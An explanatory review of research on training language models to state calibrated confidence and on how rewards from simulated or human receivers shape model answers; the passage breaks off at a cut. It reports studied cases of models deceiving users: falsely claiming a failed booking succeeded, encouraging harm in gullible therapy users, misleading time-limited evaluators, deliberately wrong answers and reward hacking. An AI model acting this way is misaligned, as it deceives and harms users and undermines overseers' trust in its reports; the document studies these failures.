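Even much stronger models have trouble judging how confident an answer sounds to people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident various hedged answers sounded. GPT-5's estimates typically missed the average human rating by about 14 points, while a small model that the researchers had trained on human ratings missed by about 7. The gap may be smaller for ordinary language, because the researchers discarded unusual ratings and kept only 1,622 of 10,000 expressions for the test. Still,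 the result suggests that human ratings could make a simulated listener more accurate, though the method would still depend on one. Li and colleagues also used a simulated reader with ConfTuner, having GPT-4o judge how confident its model sounded when it expressed doubt in words instead of percentages.

Averaging the rewards from accept-or-reject listeners with different thresholds can produce a scoring rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers users who differ in how sure they need to be before they rely on an answer. Suppose a user accepts any answer with a stated confidence above t, gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. If t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average reward for stating confidence q is q − q²/2 when the answer is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and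 −q², which is the Brier score with an extra point for a right answer. A population of listeners with every possible threshold would therefore reward exact calibration, whereas LACIE's listener has a single threshold and can't distinguish a response just above it from one far above it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with the same reward. The point for a right answer matters because a Brier score alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately answered wrongly and stated zero confidence. LACIE's ranking has the same flaw, since a rejected wrong answer ties for first place. With that point, a calibrated model whose chance of being right is p gets an average reward of p², so its reward is always higher if it tries to be right.

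If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, if the penalty counts double, a model with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.125 for an honest attempt and zero for a deliberate error stated with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models trained with badly designed rewards do learn to answer some questions wrongly in order to look calibrated. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this incentive by training only the confidence that a model states in an answer it has already given.

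On questions that require combining several documents, Damani and colleagues' method reduced calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward to a model's confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

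Some of the improvement is possible without training. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had models play 50 rounds of a game that scored their confidence, then included the record of the game in later prompts. Average calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.13, but asking the models to reason step by step, without the game, had already reduced it to 0.17.

### Matching words to the model's own consistency

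Other methods train models to choose hedges that match how consistently they give the same answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question and measured how often the responses contradicted one another. They then added hedges based on studies of how people interpret such phrases, such as "likely" for an answer consistent with 60% of the samples. Three small models improved from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means the wording matches consistency perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

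Larger models have the same problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70 on a refined version of the scale, even with prompts designed to help. Their training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 when it stated its confidence in numbers, and to 0.82 when another model rewrote those numbers as hedges.

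A model can score perfectly on this scale and still mislead people. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, this training teaches it to sound certain of that answer. Consistency is useful evidence that an answer is correct when the model's errors are random guesses, but not when the model has learned a popular misconception.

There is little human evidence for these later methods. Li and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, and Eikema and colleagues report mainly benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues recruited people, who preferred their model's wording to that of Eikema's method at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness and similar qualities. But these people compared styles of hedging and did not decide whether to accept an answer. A study would need nearly 400 wrong answers from each model to detect a fall in false acceptances from 50% to 40%. That is about ten times as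 many as in LACIE's human test, and judging them would take far more than five people.

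## Training a model so that readers make calibrated forecasts

LACIE's simulated listener only accepts or rejects a short answer, mostly based on its tone. Band and colleagues trained a model to write whole paragraphs and rewarded it based on the probabilities a simulated reader stated after reading them. The reward is high when the reader gives a high probability to the right answer to a related question, so the training directly rewards accurate beliefs in the reader.

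### Calibration that depends on the reader

Suppose a doctor asks a language model for a note about a patient, reads it, and later has to decide which of two conditions the patient has. Band and colleagues write x for the question, y for the right answer and z for the text. The reader function f(x, z) turns the question and the text into a probability for each possible answer. If the note leaves the doctor 60% sure of condition A and 40% sure of condition B, then f(x, z) = (0.6, 0.4).

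A model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated after she reads the model's text. In the strictest version, every probability in a forecast must match how often that outcome occurs among cases given the same forecast. For example, among all the patients to whom a doctor assigns a 60% chance of condition A and a 40% chance of condition B, 60% must have A and 40% must have B. A weaker version, confidence calibration, covers only the answer the reader thinks most likely. When she gives her top answer a probability of β, that answer should be right a fraction β of the time.

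This definition works for long answers. A paragraph may make twenty claims, so it has no single level of confidence to check, but a reader's forecast on one question is a list of probabilities, which a proper scoring rule can evaluate.

If 90% of the claims that a model marks "90%" are correct, a reader who takes the figure at face value will be calibrated on those claims. A reader who distrusts AI and moves every figure halfway towards 50% will be only 70% sure of them, which is underconfident. Whether the model is calibrated therefore depends on how the reader interprets its text.

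### Why calibrated forecasts help with decisions

Band and colleagues justify their target with a theorem that Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021. The theorem guarantees that a calibrated reader can work out in advance how well her decisions will turn out on average, and that acting on her forecasts will serve her at least as well as any other rule for turning those forecasts into actions.

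A doctor must decide whether to treat each patient for condition A or condition B, and treating the wrong one adds ten days in hospital. When she is 60% sure of A and treats for it, she expects an average of four extra days per patient. If her forecasts are calibrated, that is the actual average across all such patients. If only 40% of them have A, the average is six days, and she would have done better to treat for B.

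Both guarantees apply only to the reader for whom the model is calibrated. The doctor's sceptical colleague, who reads the same notes, gets neither guarantee. The proof also assumes that the text does not affect the right answer. That assumption holds for trivia, but not for a note that affects whether a patient takes her medicine.

Weaker forms of calibration support a narrower range of decisions. Confidence calibration is enough when the reader either picks an answer or declines to, all wrong answers are equally bad, and declining carries a fixed penalty. Few medical decisions meet these conditions, since missing a cancer is much worse than missing a cold. ECE, the main measure that Band and colleagues report, measures only confidence calibration, so their results support a guarantee only for this narrower range of decisions.

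### Teaching the model to state its confidence

The training has two stages. Band and colleagues began with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and 10,000 trivia questions. For each question, they sampled eight paragraphs from the model. Anthropic's Claude 2 then combined them into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If seven of the eight paragraphs named the band Alt-J and one named Blur, the summary might give Alt-J a likelihood of about 90%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries so that it would write such a paragraph in one attempt.

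Later work supports this approach. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single piece of text can convey the range of answers a model would give if asked many times. They hid words in a fresh answer and compared how another model filled them in after seeing a summary and after seeing 50 sampled answers. Summaries that a model wrote after seeing 10 or 20 of its own answers usually captured the range better than a single ordinary answer did. Asking a model to describe the possibilities without showing it samples was no more reliable than the ordinary answer, even for models trained to reason at length. When a large Qwen model reasoned step by step, it often listed alternatives that it almost never gave when sampled. Models apparently can't report their own uncertainty accurately on request, which is a reason to train them on summaries of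 real samples.

This stage can train the model to sound certain of a misconception, as can other methods that match a model's wording to how consistent its answers are. The second stage therefore uses an answer key.

### A cheap substitute for the reader

In the second stage, the model writes paragraphs, each paragraph receives a score, and training makes high-scoring paragraphs more likely. Band and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds of 512 paragraphs each, or nearly 770,000 readings, which would have been expensive even with Claude as the reader.

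They therefore trained a surrogate reader, a cheap model that imitates a more expensive one. Claude first made forecasts on 20,000 questions from paragraphs, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Two smaller models then learned to reproduce its forecasts. One lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question. The other gives each listed answer a probability in turn, and any unlisted answer gets zero. The surrogate thus imitates Claude, which was itself standing in for a human reader.

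### What the reward favours

The main part of the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the right answer. One of the trivia questions asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples, which is *Treasure Island*. Here are the rewards for four possible paragraphs, using the settings that Band and colleagues chose:

| What the paragraph conveys | Log of the right answer's probability | Normalisation penalty | Reward after adding 5 |
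|---|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* 60%, *Tom Sawyer* 40% | −0.51 | 0 | 4.49 |
| *Treasure Island* 5%, *Tom Sawyer* 95% | −3.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| *Tom Sawyer* 100% | −9.21 | 0 | −4.21 |
| *Treasure Island*, *Tom Sawyer* and *The Wizard of Oz*, 90% each | −0.11 | 8.5 | −3.61 |

The first paragraph scores about 2.5 higher than the second. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so raising the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10% adds as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Leaving the right answer out altogether lowers the score sharply. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the researchers treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which gives the −9.21 in the third row. Fang and colleagues, who also used a logarithmic rule in their calibration game, avoided the same problem by capping stated confidence below 100%. Training a model this way strongly rewards it for mentioning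 unlikely answers. That may help a doctor who would otherwise overlook a rare disease, but it could tire someone who only wanted the name of a book.

Because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, an unsure model also gets the best average score by reporting its uncertainty accurately. If it has a 60% chance of being right about *Treasure Island*, and *Tom Sawyer* is the only alternative, its average score before the constant is −0.67 if it states 60% and −1.23 if it states 95%.

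The fourth row shows why the reward needs a normalisation penalty. The surrogate assigns a probability to each answer separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Without a penalty, the model could learn to write paragraphs that make every candidate sound almost certain, and it would score well whichever was right. Band and colleagues subtract five times the gap between the total and 1. They prove that with any multiplier above 1, honest, normalised forecasts score best again. In the fourth paragraph the total is 2.7, so the penalty is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5. Doubling every probability adds only 0.69 to the logarithm, but it raises the total from 1 to 2, which adds a penalty of 5.

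They add a constant of 5 to every reward. This doesn't change which forecast is best, but they report that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers intended.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point after the first stage. For each paragraph, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the paragraph's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. If a paragraph has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.30, about as much as the model gains by raising the forecast probability of the right answer from 60% to 80%. The surrogate was trained on the starting model's paragraphs, so its forecasts are less trustworthy for text that looks very different. The penalty limits how far the model can move toward odd phrasings that improve the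 surrogate's forecasts but mean nothing to people.

### Accuracy and calibration

Band and colleagues compared their model with one that they trained on the same data to give right answers, with no reward for expressing doubt. This is how the two did:

| Test | Reader | Accuracy, factuality training | Accuracy, calibration training | ECE, factuality training | ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
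| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | Human | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| *Jeopardy!* questions | Simulated | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Science exams | Simulated | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | Claim-by-claim check | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Calibration error fell sharply on every test, and accuracy did not fall. But the factuality-trained model almost never stated its confidence, so the researchers counted every simulated forecast from its paragraphs as 100% confident. This makes its ECE equal to its error rate, so the ECE adds no information about calibration. A reader who knew that this model was right 63% of the time could assign every answer a probability of 63% and have an ECE of zero. Assuming total trust is harsh but not absurd, because people rarely override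 an answer that expresses no doubt.

Comparing the two stages of training avoids this problem because both versions state their confidence. On TriviaQA with the simulated reader, the second stage, reinforcement learning, reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.7%. Most of the improvement over the factuality-trained model had already come from the summaries. Prompting could produce much of this improvement in a stronger model. GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.21 when asked only to include probabilities, and 0.12 when shown eight example summaries.

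The training transferred only partly to science. On the biomedical questions, accuracy was 38.9% and ECE was 0.34. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, readers were about 73% confident on average. One question asked which GTPases, a family of enzymes, a cell needs to activate a growth regulator called mTORC1 in response to amino acids. The trained model gave a 70% probability to mTORC1 itself, which is not a GTPase, and 10% to the right answer, Rag GTPases. Its paragraph at least included the right answer, while the factuality-trained model confidently named something else.

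The researchers also had both models write biographies of 500 people, a task neither had trained on. Claude split each biography into claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and translated words such as "likely" into probabilities. Nobody made forecasts from the biographies, so the test measures whether stated confidence matched accuracy, not what readers would believe. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their models also made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For example, stating with certainty that someone "had a profound impact" on motor racing can make a biography more accurate without telling the reader much.

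### What the human readers did

The results for human readers are close to those for simulated readers. For each of 1,008 trivia questions, Band and colleagues gave workers the question, the right answer and a paragraph from each of three models. The workers recorded how confident each paragraph would make them in its leading answer and whether that answer was right. Because the instructions told them to read literally and ignore what they knew, their task was closer to transcribing the confidence in a text than to deciding what to believe. The test shows that the stated percentages were clear and matched how often the answers were right, but it does not show that ordinary readers would adopt them.

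The researchers also measured how well the workers agreed with Claude and with each other:

| Paragraphs from | Confidence, workers and Claude | Confidence, between workers | Correctness, workers and Claude | Correctness, between workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-trained model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Model after the first stage | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Model after both stages | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

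The confidence figures are correlations and the correctness figures are Cohen's kappa. Band and colleagues call the agreement between simulated and human readers high, which is fair for correctness but overstated for confidence. A correlation of 0.63 means that Claude's forecasts account for about 40% of the variation in people's. For the fully trained model, the workers agreed with each other much better than they agreed with Claude. Agreement between workers was measured on only 5% of the sample, about 50 questions, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

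Even these figures probably overstate how well Claude represents people. Of 117 workers who took a first test, 15 reached the main task. The researchers then dropped five of them and their labels because their agreement with Claude had fallen below a kappa of 0.40. Some of the five may have become careless, but removing people who disagree with a simulation inevitably raises its measured agreement with those who remain.

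### When low calibration error tells the reader nothing

A model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, but a much more useful model can have the same ECE. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Both models have an ECE of zero.

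The difference between the two models matters when a reader has to act on their answers. Suppose she loses 1 point for accepting a wrong answer and 0.25 points for looking up the right one. With the first model, accepting an answer loses her 0.30 points on average, so she looks up everything and loses 0.25 per question. With the second, she accepts the 90% answers, at an average loss of 0.10, and looks up the rest, for an overall average loss of 0.175. The theorem about decisions applies equally to both models, because it compares different ways of using the forecasts she has and doesn't compare those forecasts with better ones.

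The logarithmic score does separate the two models, averaging −0.61 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so training with it rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Band and colleagues did not use it for evaluation because its penalties can be infinite, and relied on ECE instead. To check that their model did not just state its average accuracy every time, they plotted accuracy against confidence. Such a model would appear as a single point, but theirs covered a wide range of confidence and stayed close to the diagonal on TriviaQA.

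A Brier score or a measure of discrimination would quantify the same check. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports both. It extends Band and colleagues' definition to systems that look up documents before answering. Its method predicts how likely a user is to decide correctly if the answer draws on a given document, and picks the most promising of 20 documents. On questions that require facts from several documents, discrimination between right and wrong decisions was 72%, compared with 61% for the better of two methods that rank documents by relevance. The Brier score fell from 0.30 to 0.21 and ECE from 0.25 to 0.11.

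All the users in that study were language models. Jang and colleagues represented differences in users' caution by varying the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. This is a poor way to represent caution, because a cautious person wants stronger evidence before acting rather than choosing less randomly.

### Is reading easy?

The method works only if a small model can stand in for a reader. Band and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task". If a paragraph lists the possible answers with a percentage beside each, the reader only has to copy the percentages. They acknowledge that many of their model's confidence statements are this unambiguous, and suggest studying how people interpret vaguer ones.

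The training questions make the reader's task even easier. Each request to the model rewords the test question, as in "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is", so the paragraph nearly always answers that question directly. Real users often ask about a subject in general and draw their own conclusions later.

Reading is much harder when a text misleads by implication, which even a hedge can do. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Most readers would conclude that he was born in one of the two, but he was born in South Africa.

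The drug example is even harder. Suppose the question is whether the drug works, and the paragraph says only that 8 of 10 patients recovered. A surrogate that kept strictly to the text would find no answer to extract, so it would return an empty list and give the paragraph a very low reward. But it would do the same to a paragraph that gave both recovery figures and left the conclusion to the reader. To distinguish the two, the surrogate has to predict what people will infer, which depends on background assumptions it was trained to ignore.

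This is a weakness of the surrogate, not of the definition. If the surrogate predicted people's inferences, the logarithmic score would favour disclosing both figures. The trusting reader of the partial answer gives a probability of 0.2 to the truth, that the drug does not work, which scores −1.61. After seeing both figures, she gives it 0.9, which scores −0.11. LACIE could reward leaving out the placebo figure, but this reward would penalise the omission heavily, provided the questions included whether the drug works.

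The best evidence that a simulated reader can get such inferences wrong comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to write hints that help people judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a social media post. The hints point to features of the post without giving a verdict or a percentage, so readers have to work out what those features imply. The reward is again the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader chooses correctly, plus a constant.

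Shu and colleagues built one simulated reader from 21,263 decisions by volunteers and another from the same number of decisions by a language model told to act like a person. In that role, the model recognised AI writing correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the volunteers. In a test with 693 people, those who saw hints trained against the human-based reader were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for hints trained against the model-based one. This is probably because the language model could already recognise AI writing, so its choices revealed little about which hints help people who can't. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to hide the answers from LACIE's listener because of a similar problem.

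The higher accuracy may come from people following the model's guess rather than judging the posts better themselves. A hint about "informal emotive language" suggests a human author without saying so, and the trained model may have learned to convey its guess through such hints. The reward would be the same whether a hint helped people weigh the evidence or steered them to the model's guess. Researchers could distinguish the two by looking at posts the model misjudges. If the hints mainly steer people, those who see them should do worse on these posts than those who don't.

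## When training rewards the receiver's approval

LACIE and the calibration training of Band and colleagues both check answers against an answer key. Developers usually also train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which doesn't need one. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the language model to get high predicted ratings. The receiver is still part of the training, but the reward is for the receiver's approval, whether or not the answer leaves them believing something true.

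Approval and accuracy can rank two answers in opposite orders. Suppose people who ask about the drug rate the answer they get from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Average rating | Belief that the drug works | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 patients recovered | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 8 of 10 patients recovered, and so did 8 of 10 on placebo | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The ratings are invented, but someone hoping for a treatment could easily prefer the first answer. Training on ratings would make the partial answer more common, while training on squared error would make the full one more common. This can happen even with careful raters, because they can't mark an answer down for an omission they don't know about.

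### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

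The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website, and the other from human judgements of arguments about similar passages. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

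| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False acceptances, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so laziness doesn't explain the change.

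The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and picked out real quotations that seemed to support wrong answers, which is a form of paltering. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators had trouble following. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Wen and colleagues also recorded evaluators' confidence, but their bonuses discouraged anyone from choosing 50%, so those figures can't give meaningful Brier scores.

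The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The speaker model was given so little of the passage that, by GPT-4o's estimate, it could not have worked out the answer to about 86% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with chatbot preferences, but gave both the speaker and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

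They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reading reward. They also looked for training in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, which could miss cases where wrong answers become more convincing without accuracy falling. Their criticism still changes what the reading results mean. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the model seldom had the information to find the right answer, and the reward could not distinguish it from wrong ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the approval can't check the answer.

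This criticism applies less to the programming results, although the training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Unlike paid raters, who are usually anonymous to the model, users may have told it a lot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users. Most were played by Llama 3 8B, the same small model they were training.

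In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Simulated users tended to give the assistant lower ratings for admitting the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement, and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It could still target gameable users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

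No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm. The study therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

Researchers could easily miss harm of this kind. If an answer raises a false belief by 40 points in 2% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average rise is 0.8 points, and a panel of 100 would include about two affected users. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original therapy model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

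Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question contains no false statement for a filter to catch. Adding ordinary safety data also did little to make the therapy chatbot less harmful, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

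Answers that win simulated approval can win human approval too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a small Llama model to write sales pitches that a simulated audience preferred. Human participants then chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). GPT-4o judged that 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%. The paper reports this as a 14% increase, but it is only about three more pitches in a thousand, so the misrepresentation GPT-4o detected can't explain most of the extra approval. The pitches may have been better written, or they may have misled people in ways the check missed. Asking participants what they believed about each product would help separate these explanations.

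### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting the rating after the user sees the outcome of their decision. In their main setting, a shopper chooses among three products with help from a chatbot. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. After the shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, such as the new television lacking the 8K resolution the shopper needed. The shopper then judges the conversation, and training favours conversations that get better judgements. During training, Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper and simulated the outcomes.

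A shopper's immediate rating depends on their expectations, which the chatbot can inflate, while a delayed rating depends more on what happened. The researchers argue that the method can work even if the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own predictions, as long as those predictions don't depend on what it told the shopper.

They also measured how good each decision was. A shopper scores −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8.

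Two hundred people recruited through Prolific then used chatbots trained with one kind of feedback or the other:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests that training on immediate satisfaction does harm by increasing unsupported positive claims. After such training, the rate of these claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

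The shopping study measured people's decisions and satisfaction, but not their beliefs. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so their later ratings could not show whether the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

Delayed feedback works for televisions because a buyer can see whether the television has the feature. It would fail for the drug because eight in ten patients recover with or without it. Most people who took the drug because of the partial answer would therefore recover, credit the drug and rate the answer highly. With delayed feedback, raters would favour the full answer only if they also learned how the placebo group did, and someone would have to supply that fact, much as someone has to supply an answer key.

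### Rewarding accurate beliefs in a conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues still use an answer key and train directly on the listener's beliefs. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's distance from the truth, divided by the number of remarks the speaker made. When several facts matter, they first add up the distances for each fact.

Suppose a house has a garage but is neither big nor quiet, and a buyer initially gives each of the three features a probability of 0.5. Her total distance from the truth is 1.5. After four remarks, she is certain that the house has a garage but gives probabilities of 0.9 to "big" and 0.8 to "quiet", so the total is 0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Belief misalignment is the increase per remark, (1.7 − 1.5)/4 = 0.05.

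Under this scoring, a speaker could reduce its penalty in two ways while misleading the buyer just as much about size and noise. The first is to add a true statement. The seller's remark about the garage offsets most of the harm from the false beliefs, and without it the score would have been 0.175. The second is to spread the same conversation over eight remarks, which would halve the score.

The researchers trained a small Llama model to play the seller, with a penalty for belief misalignment. On conversations it had not trained on, it scored 0.11 on the measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard model. Its reward for the sales task was also lower (0.40 against 0.53). Telling a much larger Llama model to be truthful did not help, since that model scored 0.75.

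The human validation is indirect because the raters judged only how deceptive each conversation was. They did not act as buyers or say what they would have believed, so the measure's correlation with their ratings does not show that the simulated beliefs resemble human ones.

In one of the study's examples, a charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues present the score of 0.25 as evidence that their measure detects omissions. But according to the beliefs they list, the simulated donor already believed before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children, so the omission added nothing to the score. The score was 0.25 because the donor wrongly came to believe that the charity had high administrative costs, and stopped believing in the kitchen the worker had described. Training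 against this donor would penalise the speaker for the donor's confusion.

### Learning the quirks of one receiver

Even with a correct answer key and a sensible measure, a speaker can learn wording that works only on the receiver it trains with. Suppose a simulated reader takes "on balance" to mean 60% confidence, while people take it to mean 85%. A speaker that is right on 60% of its doubtful questions will learn to use the phrase for them. The simulated reader's average squared error is then 0.24, the lowest possible if every such answer gets the same confidence, but the average for people is 0.30. The training score doesn't show this difference because it measures only the simulated reader's error. The penalty on drift that Band and colleagues used discourages strange new phrasings, but it would do little to discourage a phrase the model already used often.

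Work on AI agents has produced direct evidence of this problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, and that training can exploit this. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained to carry out tasks for a user simulated by a DeepSeek model. When the user's replies varied little, the agent's reward rose faster and higher than when they varied more. The paper treats this as a sign of over-optimisation and recommends more varied simulated users. The higher reward is weak evidence by itself, because a predictable user may be easier to serve. The researchers therefore also tested the agents with a user simulated by GPT-4.1.

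*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) measures the effect more clearly. Agents trained with fully forthcoming users had a task success rate about 11 percentage points lower when users withheld some information. Agents trained with the paper's own method on less forthcoming users also did well with forthcoming ones. But the researchers created both kinds of user by hiding information in the same simulation, so the result may not hold for people who are vague in other ways.

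The harm that training causes can also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou trained models to win over simulated voters described by short biographies, disinformation in the campaign messages rose by 25% on average. With voters described by age, education, income and similar traits, the average change was zero. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose with both kinds of audience, so that increase is less likely to be a quirk of one simulation.

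The most direct safeguard is to test a speaker on receivers it has never trained with. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a small user simulator, trained agents with it, and tested them with nine other user models. These agents did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5, so the most capable language model is not necessarily the best one to train with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applied the same principle to scoring by using different sets of language models as judges in training and testing.

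These studies mostly measure whether an agent completed its task, but the same test would work for beliefs. If a new simulated reader takes "on balance" to mean 80%, its average squared error is 0.28 rather than the original reader's 0.24, which reveals the problem. If the new reader also takes the phrase to mean 60%, perhaps because both models learned from similar text, the speaker passes the test even though it still misleads people.

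Training with a mixture of receivers helps most when the speaker can't tell them apart. The therapy chatbot trained with a mixture of users and learned to treat the gullible ones differently from the rest. An answer key would remove the reward for encouraging the gullible users, but a speaker could still learn a separate quirk for each simulated receiver it recognises.

Only testing the speaker with people can rule out quirks that all the simulated receivers share. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that this is hard for standard customer-service tasks, which specify the customer's requests so exactly that human participants would have to follow a script. A test of beliefs is simpler to run because participants only read an answer and report what they now think is true.

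## Comparing simulated receivers with people

A simulated receiver can stand in for people only if it reacts to answers much as they do. Researchers can check this by giving a model the answers that people have read and comparing the reactions. The result depends on what they compare, because a simulator can match people well in one respect and badly in another.

### Levels, order, effect sizes and spread

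Suppose researchers test three versions of the answer about the drug. One gives both recovery figures, one puts the placebo figure in a footnote, and one leaves it out. These are the invented shares of receivers who conclude that the drug works:

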